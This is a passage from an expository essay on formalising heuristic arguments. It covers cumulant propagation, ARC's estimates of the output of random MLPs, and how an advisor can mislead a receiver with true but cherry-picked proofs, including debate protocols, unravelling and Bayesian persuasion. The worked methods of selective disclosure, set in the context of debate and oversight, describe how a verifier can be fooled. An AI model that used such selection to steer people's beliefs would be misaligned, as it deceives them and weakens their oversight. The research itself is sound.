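The program sets the unlisted covariance to zero and returns −1.2. But a square is never negative, so neither is its average.

The mistake comes from treating X and Z as unrelated by default. Both follow Y so closely that their covariance must be at least 0.62. Christiano and colleagues think the right guess for it is probably 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which makes the estimate 0.42. The program's answer of −1.2 is impossible, but it is still closer to the truth than the 6 it would have returned without the two known covariances, since the true value cannot be more than 0.8.

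They also considered replacing any negative estimate of a square with 0, but that would discard what the program had worked out, and a simple version of the rule would violate linearity. For pairs, the program can avoid the problem by tracking all of them, which is slow but feasible. The same failure occurs with higher cumulants, but they knew of no way to fix it there without making the program exponentially slower. Cumulant propagation therefore meets all their requirements except respect for proofs. For logical circuits, it can also return probabilities below 0 or above 1, which a receiver can hardly adopt as beliefs.

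### Errors that an estimator could have predicted

In 2024 Christiano and colleagues tried a different approach, based on the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. The principle comes from ordinary probability. If a surveyor expects that a second visit will, on average, raise her estimate of how long a roof will last, she should raise it now.

Write G(Y | A) for the estimate of Y given a set of arguments A. If B is a smaller set contained in A, the property called iterated estimation requires

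G( G(Y | A) | B ) = G(Y | B).

So the current estimate is the best guess about what the estimate will be after further arguments. In the square-root example, the estimate after the first proof was 90.5. The second proof could reveal any digit from 0 to 9, so the next estimate could be any of the ten values from 86 to 95. Their average is 90.5, the same as the estimate before the second proof.

A stronger property, error orthogonality, also forbids errors that other estimates could have predicted. Suppose the surveyor's forecasts tend to be too long whenever she judges a roof to be very old. Anyone who notices the pattern can improve her forecasts by taking a few years off for old roofs, and she had all the information she needed to do it herself. In symbols, for any quantities X and Y and any sets B and C contained in A,

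G( (Y − G(Y | A)) × G(X | B) | C ) = 0.

Both properties concern the estimator's guesses about its own output, which causes two problems. A programmer might satisfy iterated estimation with a special rule that recognises questions about its own estimates and returns the current estimate, without making the program better at anything else. Even the simplest consequence of either property also involves the estimator's own code, so neither helps much in working out what the program should do with an easy question.

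They therefore looked at accuracy, which replaces the estimator's guess about its errors with its actual average error over many similar problems. An estimate f of Y is accurate with respect to another quantity X if the average of (Y − f) × X is zero. For example, let Y = 2c + 3d, where c and d are independent random numbers from the same bell curve as before, and let the estimate be 3d. The error, 2c, averages zero and is unrelated to the estimate, but it is perfectly predictable from c. The average of 2c × c is 2, so the estimate is not accurate with respect to c. Adding 2c to the estimate removes the error. In general, an estimate is accurate with respect to X exactly when adding a multiple of X to it would not reduce its average squared error.

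One way to combine two arguments is to treat the estimate from each as a predictor and use linear regression, the standard statistical method for finding the best weighted sum of predictors. The combined estimate is accurate with respect to both predictors, but the weights can be extremely hard to find.

One example is the average product of several related bell-curve variables. It equals a sum with one term for each way of dividing the variables into pairs. Four variables give 3 terms, and twenty give 654,729,075. An argument might consist of adding up some of these terms, which can be quick for certain regular patterns even when there are very many terms. The right weights for combining two such totals depend on how many terms they share. Suppose Alice and Bob have each added up 100 terms. If they have no terms in common, their totals should be added together. If they share 50, regression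 gives each total a weight of two thirds.

Christiano and colleagues prove that calculating this overlap is #P-hard when both patterns are complicated. This means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to an arbitrary logic puzzle, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that. The proof turns a puzzle into two patterns that share exactly one term for each solution.

The theorem covers only weighted sums of the two totals. The researchers conjecture that no other efficient way of combining them would be accurate either. They did find a fast method that gives approximately accurate estimates when the arguments don't overlap too much. Another reason for doubt came from using regression to estimate the permanent of a square table of numbers, which is the sum of all products that take one entry from each row and column. The regression sometimes gave a negative estimate for a table of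 positive numbers, whose permanent must be positive. A more natural formula avoided this but was not accurate. They concluded that accuracy is unlikely to be the right way to make the principle precise, and they left open whether there is a better one.

### How good the arguments are when nobody selects them

People can work out heuristic estimates by hand, even without a general estimator, and compare them with answers found by other means. Fermat's equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ in positive whole numbers is a good test case. Pierre de Fermat claimed in the seventeenth century that it has no solutions when n is greater than 2, and Andrew Wiles completed a proof in 1994.

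For n = 4 and b no larger than a, a⁴ + b⁴ lies between a⁴ and 2a⁴. Of the a⁴ whole numbers in that range, a have the form a⁴ + b⁴ and about 0.19a are fourth powers. If the two kinds of number are unrelated, the expected number of numbers of both kinds is about a × 0.19a / a⁴, or 0.19/a². This falls quickly as a grows, and for a below 6 the range contains no fourth powers. Christiano and colleagues add up the chances for every a and get a 2.8 percent chance that a solution exists.

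They then revise the figure as they notice more considerations.

| Consideration | Chance of a solution for n = 4 |
|---|---|
| None | 2.8% |
| Checking a = 6 finds no solution | 2.3% |
| Multiplying a, b and c by the same number gives another solution, so only a and b without a common factor need counting | 1.4% |
| Sums of the form a⁴ + b⁴ and fourth powers are both more common near the bottom of the range | 1.7% |
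| A fourth power always leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 5 | 2.2% |

For a = 6, the only fourth power in the range is 7⁴ = 2,401. Subtracting 6⁴ = 1,296 leaves 1,105, which is not a fourth power. The remaining corrections partly cancel, so the estimate ends close to its starting value. Checking more small cases soon lowers the chance of a solution for any n above 3 to about 0.01 percent.

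For n = 3, the same calculation gives a chance of about 0.26/a for each a. These chances add up to infinity, though very slowly, so the method wrongly predicts solutions for cubes, the only exponent for which it fails. For n = 2, it correctly predicts many solutions, such as 3² + 4² = 5².

Christiano and colleagues sampled open problems in number theory from a list of 105 Wikipedia pages and judged that they could find convincing heuristic arguments for over three quarters of them. About 30 percent of the conjectures followed from treating the primes as a random set of the right density, and about 6 percent from the kind of reasoning used for Fermat's equation. Most of the others needed an argument specific to the conjecture. They guessed that a specialist could find convincing arguments for over 90 percent.

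All the problems on the list are unsolved, so nobody can yet check how many of these arguments support the correct answer. A better test would be to ask people to argue for whichever side seems more likely on conjectures that mathematicians have since settled, choosing people who don't know the outcome.

Some historical evidence suggests that surprises in mathematics usually have reasons. In 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that slightly more primes leave a remainder of 3 than of 1 when divided by 4, although one would expect an even split. The explanation took many decades to find. The square of any odd prime leaves a remainder of 1, so if primes and their powers together split evenly, the primes alone must lean towards 3. According to Christiano and colleagues, mathematicians have now explained a significant majority of the well-studied patterns of this sort, at least heuristically. The mathematician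 Timothy Gowers proposed a similar idea in 2023, which he called a "no-coincidence principle". Even if a reason always exists, the receiver still has to worry that nobody has found it yet, just as Chebyshev's contemporaries would have had no good argument against an even split.

How much an overlooked reason matters depends on the question. Christiano and colleagues consider fifteen balls on a frictionless billiard table, all starting in the left half and moving in random directions at one metre per second. To estimate the chance that most of them are in the left half after 20 seconds, they presume that different balls move independently. This reduces the problem from sixty numbers to four and gives an answer extremely close to 50 percent. It also implies that any remaining bias to the left disappears exponentially fast. But there is a tiny chance that every ball starts out moving almost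 straight up and down the table, in which case none of them crosses to the right for a long time. After a long enough wait, this possibility accounts for most of the bias, so the calculation badly underestimates the bias even though 50 percent is still an excellent estimate of the overall chance.

### Comparing estimators with random sampling

For many questions, a simpler alternative to heuristic argument is to average the results of random cases. If a circuit outputs 1 for each of a thousand random inputs, that is better evidence that it nearly always outputs 1 than any heuristic argument would be, because no overlooked consideration can bias a random sample. But like counting twin primes, sampling doesn't explain the result, and it is useless for very rare events. Distinguishing a chance of 1 in 2²⁵⁶ from a chance of 1 in 2⁵¹² would take about 2²⁵⁶ samples.

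*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), from the Alignment Research Center, compares the two approaches on simple neural networks. Each layer of these networks multiplies its inputs by a table of weights and then applies a fixed function to each result, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The networks had random weights and were not trained. The task was to estimate each network's average output over random inputs.

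Their program uses cumulant propagation. It starts with the known distribution of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes the averages, covariances and, in versions that use more computation, the third and fourth cumulants. It never runs an input through the network. To measure its errors, they calculated nearly exact answers from about 17 billion samples per network.

In networks 256 neurons wide with two hidden layers (the layers between input and output), the best versions had an average squared error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling did with the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers, the error was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, the program began to do worse than sampling when it tracked fourth cumulants. Wu and colleagues also prove that for any fixed number of layers, a version of the program beats sampling once the network is wide enough and the required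 error is small enough. The proof covers a different class of functions from those in the main experiments, but they expect it to extend to those as well.

The accuracy of the estimate depended heavily on what the program tracked. A neuron's relation to itself is much stronger than its relation to a typical other neuron, so the program has to calculate the neuron's relation to itself more carefully. When Wu and colleagues removed the steps that do this, the error no longer shrank as the networks became wider.

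The program did even better on rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the network's last step to output whether a value exceeded a high threshold, then estimated how often it would. With 5,695 samples, sampling does worse than guessing zero for any event rarer than 1 in 5,695. Using about the same amount of compute, the program had a typical error of under 30 percent on events a hundred times rarer. The Alignment Research Center most wants the method to estimate rare events like these, because a developer would like to know about a catastrophic failure that happens once in a million uses before it happens.

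These networks are still very different from the ones people use. Wu and colleagues counted arithmetic operations, and their program's advantage is smaller in running time because they have not yet made some of its work efficient. More importantly, its guarantees hold for random weights, and training makes weights far from random. They successfully used the program to train a small network to imitate another, but it was slightly less efficient than ordinary training with samples. They suspect this is because the weights stop being random during training.

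For trained networks, Wu and colleagues think the program would probably need information about how training selected the weights. They adopt a 2025 conjecture by Eric Neyman and others at the organisation that, given this information, reasoning about a network's mechanism can match any other way of estimating its behaviour. If so, one could estimate how often one chess program beats another by analysing the rules and the strengths of their strategies, without having them play. Wu and colleagues call the conjecture bold, and their experiments support it only for wide, shallow, untrained networks.

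These experiments also did not involve an advisor. The program tracked cumulants according to a fixed rule, so nobody could leave out a correlation to push the estimate in the direction they wanted.

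## How true but selected arguments mislead

An advisor can mislead a receiver even if she proves everything she says. The sum of twenty square-root digits in the 2024 paper by Christiano and colleagues is a small enough example to calculate by hand how far she can mislead the receiver.

### Twenty digits

The paper's example sums the sixth decimal digits of √101 through √120. The receiver initially estimates each digit as 4.5, for a total of 90, while the true sum is 78. The example has no dishonest advisor, but we can add one who wants the receiver to overestimate the sum. She proves the values of only those digits that are 5 or more.

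| | Number under the root, and its digit | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | 101: 5, 104: 9, 109: 6, 110: 8, 112: 5, 113: 5, 114: 8, 115: 5, 116: 9 | 60 |
| Left out | 102: 4, 103: 1, 105: 0, 106: 0, 107: 0, 108: 4, 111: 3, 117: 3, 118: 0, 119: 2, 120: 1 | 18 |

The receiver counts 60 for the nine proved digits and 4.5 for each of the other eleven, which gives 60 + 49.5 = 109.5. This estimate is off by 31.5, while the one it would have made alone was off by only 12. Yet anyone with a good calculator can confirm every proof. For example, 104 lies between the squares of 10.198039 and 10.198040, so the digit for √104 is 9. The advisor could raise the estimate to 107.5 with just the proofs for the two 9s, the two 8s and the 6.

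The receiver is right about every digit the advisor proved, so its error comes entirely from the other eleven. It still estimates those at 4.5 each, but they average about 1.6.

Christiano and colleagues (2022) call this way of updating deductive. If one term of a sum is larger than expected, the estimate of the sum rises by the same amount, which is correct no matter who picked the term. A receiver that also reasons inductively treats the terms it has seen as a sample of the rest. That works well for terms drawn at random, but not for terms that an advisor has picked. If the receiver treated the nine proved digits as a fair sample, it would guess that the others also average 6.7 and would estimate the sum at 133.

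The advisor can mislead even a purely deductive receiver further by proving less about each digit. If an argument only narrows a digit to a range, the receiver guesses the middle of that range. She could prove, for each root, only that the digit is no smaller than its true value. The digit for √103 is 1, so she proves that it is at least 1, and the receiver raises its guess from 4.5 to 5, the average of the digits from 1 to 9. After she has done this for all twenty roots, the receiver has a proof that the sum is at least 78, which is the exact answer, but its estimate is 129, which is 51 too high.

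| What the advisor proves | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 | 12 |
| The nine digits that are 5 or more | 109.5 | 31.5 |
| The eleven digits below 5 | 58.5 | 19.5 |
| That each digit is at least its true value | 129 | 51 |
| All twenty digits | 78 | 0 |

### Longer sums

The more terms a sum has, the more an advisor gains by selecting. Without advice, a receiver who guesses the average for the sum of twenty random digits is typically off by about 13, the sum's standard deviation. An advisor who proves only the high digits leaves out about half the digits, and the receiver overestimates each of those by 2.5 on average, or about 25 in total. With 2,000 digits, the standard deviation is only about 128, but the error from selection is about 2,500. The error from selection grows faster because it goes in the same direction for every omitted digit, while chance errors partly cancel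 out.

Christiano and colleagues state that when a sum of n terms has standard deviation ε, cherry-picking can shift the estimate of the sum by an amount on the order of ε√n. For example, a sum of 10,000 independent terms, each equally likely to be +0.01 or −0.01, has a standard deviation of 1, so the receiver's initial guess of 0 is usually off by about 1. If the advisor proves the values of only the positive terms, of which there are about 5,000, the estimate rises to about 50.

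It takes many honest arguments to protect the receiver from a dishonest advisor. Suppose an honest advisor proves some of the 10,000 terms, and a dishonest one then chooses which of the remaining terms to prove. The honest advisor has to prove about 9,800 terms to keep the dishonest one from shifting the estimate by more than 1. By then the receiver has nearly calculated the sum and hardly needs advice.

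### When the estimate never settles

The receiver is sure to be right about a finite sum once it has seen every term, but for some infinite sums, no number of arguments guarantees a correct answer.

Suppose the terms of a series have sizes 1, 1/2^(2/3), 1/3^(2/3) and so on, or about 1, 0.63, 0.48 and 0.40. A complicated rule gives each term a plus or minus sign, and to the receiver the signs look like coin flips, so it sensibly guesses 0 for each term and for the total. If the signs were random, the variance of the total would be the sum of the squared sizes, about 3.6. The total would be finite with probability 1, and its standard deviation would be the square root of the variance, about 1.9.

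But the positive terms alone add up to infinity, so if the advisor works through the series and proves only those, she can raise the estimate as high as she likes. About 200 proofs bring it to 10, and about 150,000 bring it to 100.

Having seen earlier arguments doesn't protect the receiver. The positive terms alone have an infinite sum, as do the negative terms, and removing finitely many terms doesn't change that. An advisor can therefore always find enough new positive terms to raise the estimate by any amount, or enough new negative ones to lower it. Christiano and colleagues show that the same thing happens when the sizes are 1/x^s for any s between 1/2 and 1. In that range the terms shrink fast enough for the signed total to be finite but too slowly for their sizes to have a finite sum.

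### Two advisors with opposite aims

An obvious remedy is to hear a second advisor who wants the opposite, which is the basic idea of debate protocols. This works for the twenty digits, but slowly. Suppose one advisor wants a high estimate and the other a low one, and they take turns proving the remaining digit that helps them most. After four proofs each, the high side has shown two 9s and two 8s, the low side has shown four 0s, and the estimate is 88, which is still off by 10 and hardly better than with no advice. After nine proofs each, the estimate is 79, but only two digits remain unproved.

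Taking turns can also favour one side. Suppose an old roof has thirty features, each of which independently has a one in three chance of adding two years to its life and a two in three chance of taking one year off. The couple expect these effects to cancel out, and they do, because ten features add twenty years in total and the other twenty features take twenty years off. If the seller's surveyor and the buyer's surveyor may each prove ten features, the seller's adds twenty years to the estimate and the buyer's subtracts only ten. The couple's estimate ends up ten years too high, even though both surveyors proved the same number of features.

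Christiano and colleagues build a series based on the same imbalance. They multiply each size by 2 with probability 1/3 or by −1 with probability 2/3, instead of by +1 or −1. Each term still averages 0, and the total is still finite with probability 1. The two advisors again take turns, and each proves the value of the largest remaining term on their own side.

Roughly every third term in the series has a 2, so the high side's kth argument is near place 3k and adds about 2/(3k)^(2/3), or 0.96/k^(2/3). Terms with a −1 are twice as common, so the low side's kth argument is near place 1.5k and subtracts about 0.76/k^(2/3). Each exchange therefore raises the estimate by about 0.20/k^(2/3). These gains shrink, but their sum grows without limit. The estimate is about 5.5 after a thousand exchanges and about 59 after a million, while the true total is typically within 3 of zero.

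Giving the low side two turns for every turn of the high side would fix this example, because the two advisors would then go through the series at the same pace and leave no gaps. But whoever sets the rules would have to know in advance how much a typical argument on each side is worth. The couple with the roof don't know that, and they need the surveyors partly to find out.

### Quantities with a known range

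No one can prove an upper or lower limit on the totals in these series. One might hope that a provable range would limit the damage and make the estimate settle.

To test this, Christiano and colleagues go back to the series with plus and minus signs and cut its total off at −1 and 1, so a total of 0.3 stays 0.3 but a total of 7 becomes 1. The new quantity provably lies between −1 and 1, and so does any reasonable estimate of it.

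An advisor who wants a high estimate proves positive terms until they add up to more than 100. The remaining terms have a standard deviation of less than 2, so the receiver gives them almost no chance of bringing the total back below 1 and moves its estimate to nearly 1. A second advisor can then prove negative terms until the proved terms add up to less than −100, which takes about 1.2 million proofs, and the estimate falls to nearly −1. The two advisors can keep raising and lowering the estimate this way forever, whatever the true value is.

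The range limits the error only to its full width of 2, and the receiver knew the range before it heard any advice. Christiano and colleagues add that combining this example with the unequal terms of 2 and −1 can produce a case where a debate, too, would oscillate forever.

Selected arguments can move a probability across most of the range from 0 to 1. Suppose the receiver starts by assigning a 50 percent probability that the total of the original series is positive. A few dozen proofs of positive terms will typically raise that to over 99 percent, and someone who has enough negative terms can later bring it close to zero.

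Christiano and colleagues point out that, in examples of this kind, further arguments can drive a true statement's probability towards zero, even for an ideal estimator and whatever supporting argument it has already seen. They hope instead that, whatever has been argued against a true statement, some reply will lift its probability off zero again. This weaker condition does little to help a receiver who must decide before the reply arrives.

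### What a proof still guarantees

In these examples, a proof verifier can still ignore who wrote a proof. Once the dishonest advisor has proved her nine digits, the sum of all twenty must lie between 60 and 159, because the other eleven can add anything from 0 to 99. The range was 0 to 180 before her proofs narrowed it, and no choice of valid proofs could make it exclude the true sum. A receiver who only wants to know whether the sum is more than 50 now knows that it is, whatever her motives.

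To make a best guess, the receiver must decide where in the range the sum probably lies. None of the advisor's proofs settles that, so the receiver assumes a value of 4.5 for each missing digit. The receiver can therefore safely accept a proved statement and everything that follows logically from it, whoever supplied the proof, but cannot safely rely on what they infer about the rest.

This limit also affects receivers that accept only proofs. In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, Abram Demski considers programs that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and revise them by the ordinary rules of probability whenever they are given a proof. He shows that for any such program, someone can present valid proofs in an order that stops its probabilities from settling. At any point, that person can drive the probability of a wide variety of other statements up or down as much as they like.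 A follow-up, *You can't beat a troll by predicting it*, sketches a result suggesting that this is fairly easy, even for someone without the computing power to find the most influential proofs.

Demski's main concern was that a mathematician might mislead herself in this way. As she chooses which proofs to look at next, she can happen on a run of results that all point the same way and become extremely confident, though nobody intended to mislead her. A surveyor who always starts with the parts of a roof that tend to last longest could likewise become too confident that the roof is sound.

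*An Untrollable Mathematician* describes a reasoner meant to avoid the problem. Its beliefs become fully coherent in the limit, provided that its environment eventually presents every logical truth. This is better than beliefs that swing forever. But there are infinitely many logical truths, and a receiver can't infer from coherence in the limit how far to trust its estimate after the first thousand proofs.

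### Which quantities are vulnerable

Christiano and colleagues reply that the estimates remain reasonable when nobody has cherry-picked the arguments. They also think the failures occur only with badly behaved quantities. They offer this as an impression, without proof. If someone has cherry-picked the arguments, they say, a receiver would need sensible beliefs about how the advisor chose them, which a heuristic estimator doesn't have.

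Examples where selection can do little harm are easy to find. If the terms of the series had sizes 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, the sizes would have a finite sum. All the terms after the first thousand would add up to less than 0.001, so an advisor could not use them to move the estimate by more than that. The known corrections to the estimated number of twin primes shrink in a similar way. Once the student has the corrections for 2, 3, 5 and 7, those for all larger primes lower the estimate by less than 4 percent, so an advisor can't mislead the student much by choosing which of them to reveal. To mislead the student more, she would have to find a new kind of correction.

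In both cases, a few arguments cover nearly everything that matters. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some condition like a finite sum of sizes would guarantee that estimates settle, but they don't know how to define it for quantities in general. They are disappointed that a provable range isn't enough.

The reply is less reassuring for long finite sums. A receiver could in principle check every term in a sum of 10,000 small terms, yet selection can still produce an error fifty times the usual one. The sum is vulnerable because its terms are all about the same size, so no short list of them covers most of the total. Many practical questions may be like this. The couple are fairly safe once they have heard about the rafters if the life of the roof depends mainly on those. But if it depends on hundreds of small details, a surveyor can choose among them almost at will, and the couple may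 not know which kind of roof they have.

Christiano and colleagues write that if their impression is wrong, and a subtler kind of cherry-picking could keep estimates of arbitrary quantities from settling, their goal of an estimator that holds steady against an adversary would be impossible. They add that this would put the whole project of formalising heuristic arguments in doubt.

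## Allowing for how the arguments were chosen

When an advisor proved only the digits of 5 or more, the receiver valued each of the eleven missing digits at 4.5 and estimated the sum at 109.5, but the true sum was 78. If the receiver knows that she proves every digit of 5 or more, it can infer that each missing digit is from 0 to 4. Those values average 2, so the eleven missing digits should total about 22. Adding the 60 she proved gives an estimate of 82, which reduces the error from 31.5 to 4.

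### Updating on the advisor's choice

When an advisor presents an argument, the receiver learns both what it says and that the advisor chose to present it. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, the receiver compares how likely the evidence would be under each possibility, and the advisor's choice is part of that evidence. The advisor would have proved the digit for √102 if it were 7 but kept quiet if it were 3, so her silence rules out 7 but not 3. The same reasoning narrows the digit to 0–4, even though the receiver has seen no proof about √102.

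Eliezer Yudkowsky's *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007) illustrates the problem with a clever arguer hired to sell a closed box that may contain a diamond. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, and that boxes with diamonds are more likely than empty ones to have one. The law forbids him to say anything false, but he can leave facts out. If the buyer considers only the content of each remark, every favourable fact he mentions will make her more confident that the box holds a diamond. A buyer who realises that he would have mentioned any other good sign can treat the absence of further signs as evidence that the box is empty.

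The heuristic estimators that Christiano and colleagues describe have no input for this information. Yet their principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors shows the problem. Before the advisor starts, the receiver can expect about ten of the twenty digits to be 5 or more, and those ten to average 7. If it plans to value each of the ten digits it isn't shown at 4.5, it can predict that its estimate will rise from 90 to about 115. If it values them at 2 each instead, it expects to end up at 70 + 20 = 90, where it started.

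Once the receiver allows for selection, an argument for a high sum can lower its estimate. Suppose it knows that the advisor will prove only the single highest digit, and she proves a 6. None of the other nineteen digits can then be more than 6, so the estimate should fall from 90 to about 60. A receiver that ignored how she chose the digit would instead raise its estimate to 91.5, because 6 is above average. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away from that belief*, an essay on Gwern.net, describes the same effect in a model that treats each argument as a random draw from a bell curve. People who become more confident after hearing a weak argument against their view may be reasoning that a better argument would have come up if there were one, though they are often called irrational.

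### What a wrong guess about the rule costs

Suppose the advisor proves only the two 9s, the two 8s and the 6, which add up to 40. The receiver's estimate depends heavily on how it thinks she chose them.

| Rule the receiver assumes | Average of the fifteen missing digits | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| She picked five roots without looking at their digits | 4.5 | 107.5 |
| She proves the five highest digits | a little under 3 | about 83 |
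| She proves every digit of 6 or more | 2.5 | 77.5 |
| She proves every digit of 5 or more | 2 | 70 |

If her real rule is "6 or more" and the receiver assumes "5 or more", its estimate is 8 too low. That error is still much smaller than the 29.5 it would make by ignoring selection.

The receiver can divide its probability between rules. Each digit has a 60 percent chance of being missing under the "6 or more" rule and a 50 percent chance under the "5 or more" rule, so fifteen missing digits are about 15 times as likely under "6 or more" as under "5 or more". If the receiver gave the two rules equal probability at first, it should now put about 94 percent on "6 or more", which brings its estimate to about 77.

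Wrong guesses do more harm when the advisor has an innocent reason for her silence. Suppose she proves that the digit for √101 is 5 and then runs out of time. A receiver that is certain of the "5 or more" rule assumes the other nineteen digits average 2 and estimates the sum at 43, which is 35 too low. If it had taken her proof at face value, it would have estimated 90.5, which is 12.5 too high. A receiver less certain of the rule would notice that having only one digit of 5 or more among twenty is very unlikely, and would start to doubt the rule.

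An advisor can also exploit a fixed assumption. If she wants a low estimate from a receiver that always assumes "5 or more", she can say nothing, and the receiver will put the sum at 40. Allowing for selection makes a receiver safe on average if its beliefs about the advisor are roughly right, but not against an adversary who knows those beliefs.

### Unravelling

An advisor who wants a high estimate has reason to change her rule once the receiver understands it. If the receiver values every missing digit at 2, she gains by proving the 3s and 4s as well. The receiver can anticipate this and assign a lower value to the digits still missing, which gives her reason to prove more of them.

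| Digits she proves | Their sum | Missing digits | Assumed average | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 60 | 11 | 2 | 82 |
| 3 or more | 74 | 7 | 1 | 81 |
| 2 or more | 76 | 6 | 0.5 | 79 |
| 1 or more | 78 | 4 | 0 | 78 |

The process ends when only the zeros are missing and the receiver knows the exact sum. Economists call this unravelling, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each analysed it in 1981. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) explains that the advisor gains nothing by concealing something, because the receiver assumes the worst about it. The outcome is an equilibrium, meaning that neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour.

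The same suspicion works against the advisor who proved only that each digit was at least its true value. The trusting receiver ended up at 129. A suspicious receiver assumes that she would have proved a higher limit if she could, so it takes each lower limit as the digit itself and gets exactly 78.

In principle, then, a receiver can learn the whole truth from a hostile advisor without working out any digits, but only if it knows what she wants and several other conditions hold.

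Proofs must be easy enough to be worth giving. If the advisor won't give a proof unless it raises the estimate by more than 3, she can prove only the digits of 6 or more. The receiver then values a missing digit at 2.5, the average of 0 to 5, so proving a 5 would raise the estimate by only 2.5. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) points out that a disclosure cost stops unravelling only if it is large enough to outweigh the benefit of disclosure.

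The receiver must also know that the advisor has the information, a condition Ronald Dye studied in 1985. Suppose there is an even chance that the advisor has worked out any given digit, and the receiver can't tell which ones she knows. A missing digit may be one she never calculated, so the receiver estimates it at about 3.6. She proves the digits she knows that are 4 or more and hides the lower ones. The receiver's estimates are still right on average, but only because it knows that the chance is even.

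Finally, the receiver must be able to respond to small differences. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) examines what happens when the receiver has only a few possible actions. Suppose the old roof is equally likely to last 6, 8 or 14 years, and the couple will buy the house if they expect the roof to last at least ten. The seller's surveyor proves that it will last at least eight. That leaves 8 and 14, which average 11, so the couple buy. A seller with a 14-year roof has no reason to prove more, since the couple will buy anyway. The couple therefore can't infer that a seller who proves nothing more has an 8-year roof, so a seller with an 8-year roof also makes the sale.

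The couple could instead treat "at least eight" as exactly eight and refuse to buy. A seller with a 14-year roof would then prove it will last that long, and everything would unravel as before. Both patterns are equilibria, so to work out what silence means, the couple need to know both the seller's interests and how sellers expect buyers to interpret it.

### Claims the receiver cannot check

The surveyor can't prove most of what she knows about a roof. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed this kind of advice in 1982, in what is now called a cheap-talk model, where an advisor can say anything without effort or penalty and nobody can verify it. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) groups their work with Grossman's and Milgrom's in one literature on how much it matters whether claims can be verified.

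Suppose similar roofs last from 0 to 20 years, with every lifetime equally likely, and the surveyor wants the couple to believe that theirs will last two years longer than it will. If they took her figure literally, she would add two years. If they subtracted two to correct for this, she would add four, so no exact figure she gives can be credible.

However, she can credibly tell them whether the roof will last more or less than six years. If she says "less", they expect 3 years on average, and if she says "more", they expect 13. When the roof will last exactly six years, she would like them to believe eight, which is equally far from 3 and 13. If it will last less than six years, she prefers them to believe 3, and if it will last longer, she prefers 13, so she has no reason to lie. If she wanted to exaggerate by five years or more, she couldn't credibly tell them anything.

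To interpret her correctly, the couple must know roughly how much she wants to exaggerate. They may know that about a surveyor on commission, but it is much harder to know about an advisor whose aims they don't understand.

Heuristic arguments often contain both kinds of claim. In the half page about twin primes, the student can check each line but not the number theorist's assurance that nothing is missing. That assurance can matter more to an honest estimate than any of the lines.

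### Committing in advance

Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow (2011) model an advisor who chooses a test in advance and commits to reporting the result, whatever it is. They call this Bayesian persuasion. In their best-known example, a prosecutor wants a conviction, 30 percent of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50 percent. The prosecutor chooses an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three sevenths of the innocent ones. This adds up to 60 percent of all defendants. Half of those incriminated are guilty, so the judge convicts everyone the investigation incriminates.

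The judge knows exactly how the investigation works and her probabilities are correct, but she gains nothing from it. If she acquitted everyone, she would be wrong in 30 percent of cases. With the investigation she is still wrong in 30 percent, although her mistakes are now convictions of innocent people. So a receiver can allow perfectly for how an advisor produces evidence and still be no better off for listening.

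Real advisors can often run another test quietly and report only the results they like. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) finds that the advisor still gets the full benefit of commitment in every equilibrium unless two conditions hold: this benefit is greater than what she would get from full disclosure, and the receiver is truly uncertain whether she can run more tests. The prosecutor meets the first condition, since full disclosure would convict only the guilty 30 percent, so the outcome may depend on what the judge believes about the prosecutor's ability to investigate further.

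According to *From Design to Disclosure*, in a broad class of games where an advisor discloses evidence, the outcomes she could achieve by committing in advance can also arise, at least approximately, without commitment. These range from full disclosure to partial disclosure that favors the advisor, as in the prosecutor example. So a receiver can't assume from the theory alone that it will get the whole truth.

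The receiver can also commit by announcing that she will act only if she sees particular evidence, as in *Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence* (2020). The couple might say that they will buy only after seeing a recent photograph of every rafter. Similarly, a receiver that wants the digit sum could pick nine roots at random and ask for proofs of those. The advisor would then have no choice about what to prove, and estimating the other eleven digits at 4.5 each would be right on average. This is better than guessing at the advisor's motives, but it works only for evidence that the receiver knows to ask for.

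### When the advisor can think of more than the receiver

These models usually assume that the receiver knows what the advisor might know. *Covert learning and disclosure* notes that the classic work treats the possible kinds of advisor, and how common each kind is, as fixed and known to both sides. The receiver in the digit example knows that there are twenty digits, each between 0 and 9. The couple don't have a list of everything the surveyor might find in the roof. If they have never heard of woodworm, they won't notice that the surveyor didn't mention it.

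*Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) examines such a case, in which an employer hires a contractor. In one of its results, the employer has never considered that contractors might have very low costs, and no contractor has a reason to tell her. A contractor with low costs would lose money by doing so, because she would then offer less generous terms. She can't assume the worst about a possibility she hasn't thought of, so her suspicion doesn't push contractors to disclose it.

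Advisors can leave things out even if they want the receiver to do well. Davies (2022), in *Why do experts give simple advice?*, models an expert who can tell someone either to take an action or to take it only under a certain condition. The expert doesn't know whether he is competent. In one numerical case of the model, he has an even chance of being competent, and his conditional advice is right 90 percent of the time if he is and 50 percent if he isn't. Conditional advice is therefore right 70 percent of the time overall, compared with 50 percent for unconditional advice.

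But the conditional advice also puts his reputation at risk. The probability that he is competent rises from 50 to 64 percent if the advice turns out right, and falls to 17 percent if it turns out wrong. Unconditional advice leaves the probability at 50 percent either way. An expert who fears losing his reputation more than he hopes to improve it may therefore leave out the condition. Since the other person doesn't know which conditions could have mattered, she can't blame him for omitting it.

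The difficulty of finding misleading selections might protect the receiver. Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, claimed to prove that choosing which true facts to report, so as to raise someone's belief above a given level, is NP-complete, like verifying neural networks. Grastien (2025), in *Complexity Results of Persuasion*, found an error in the proof. The proof set the required level at certainty, a special case that turns out to be easy. He gave a new proof that the general problem is at least as hard as any NP-complete problem.

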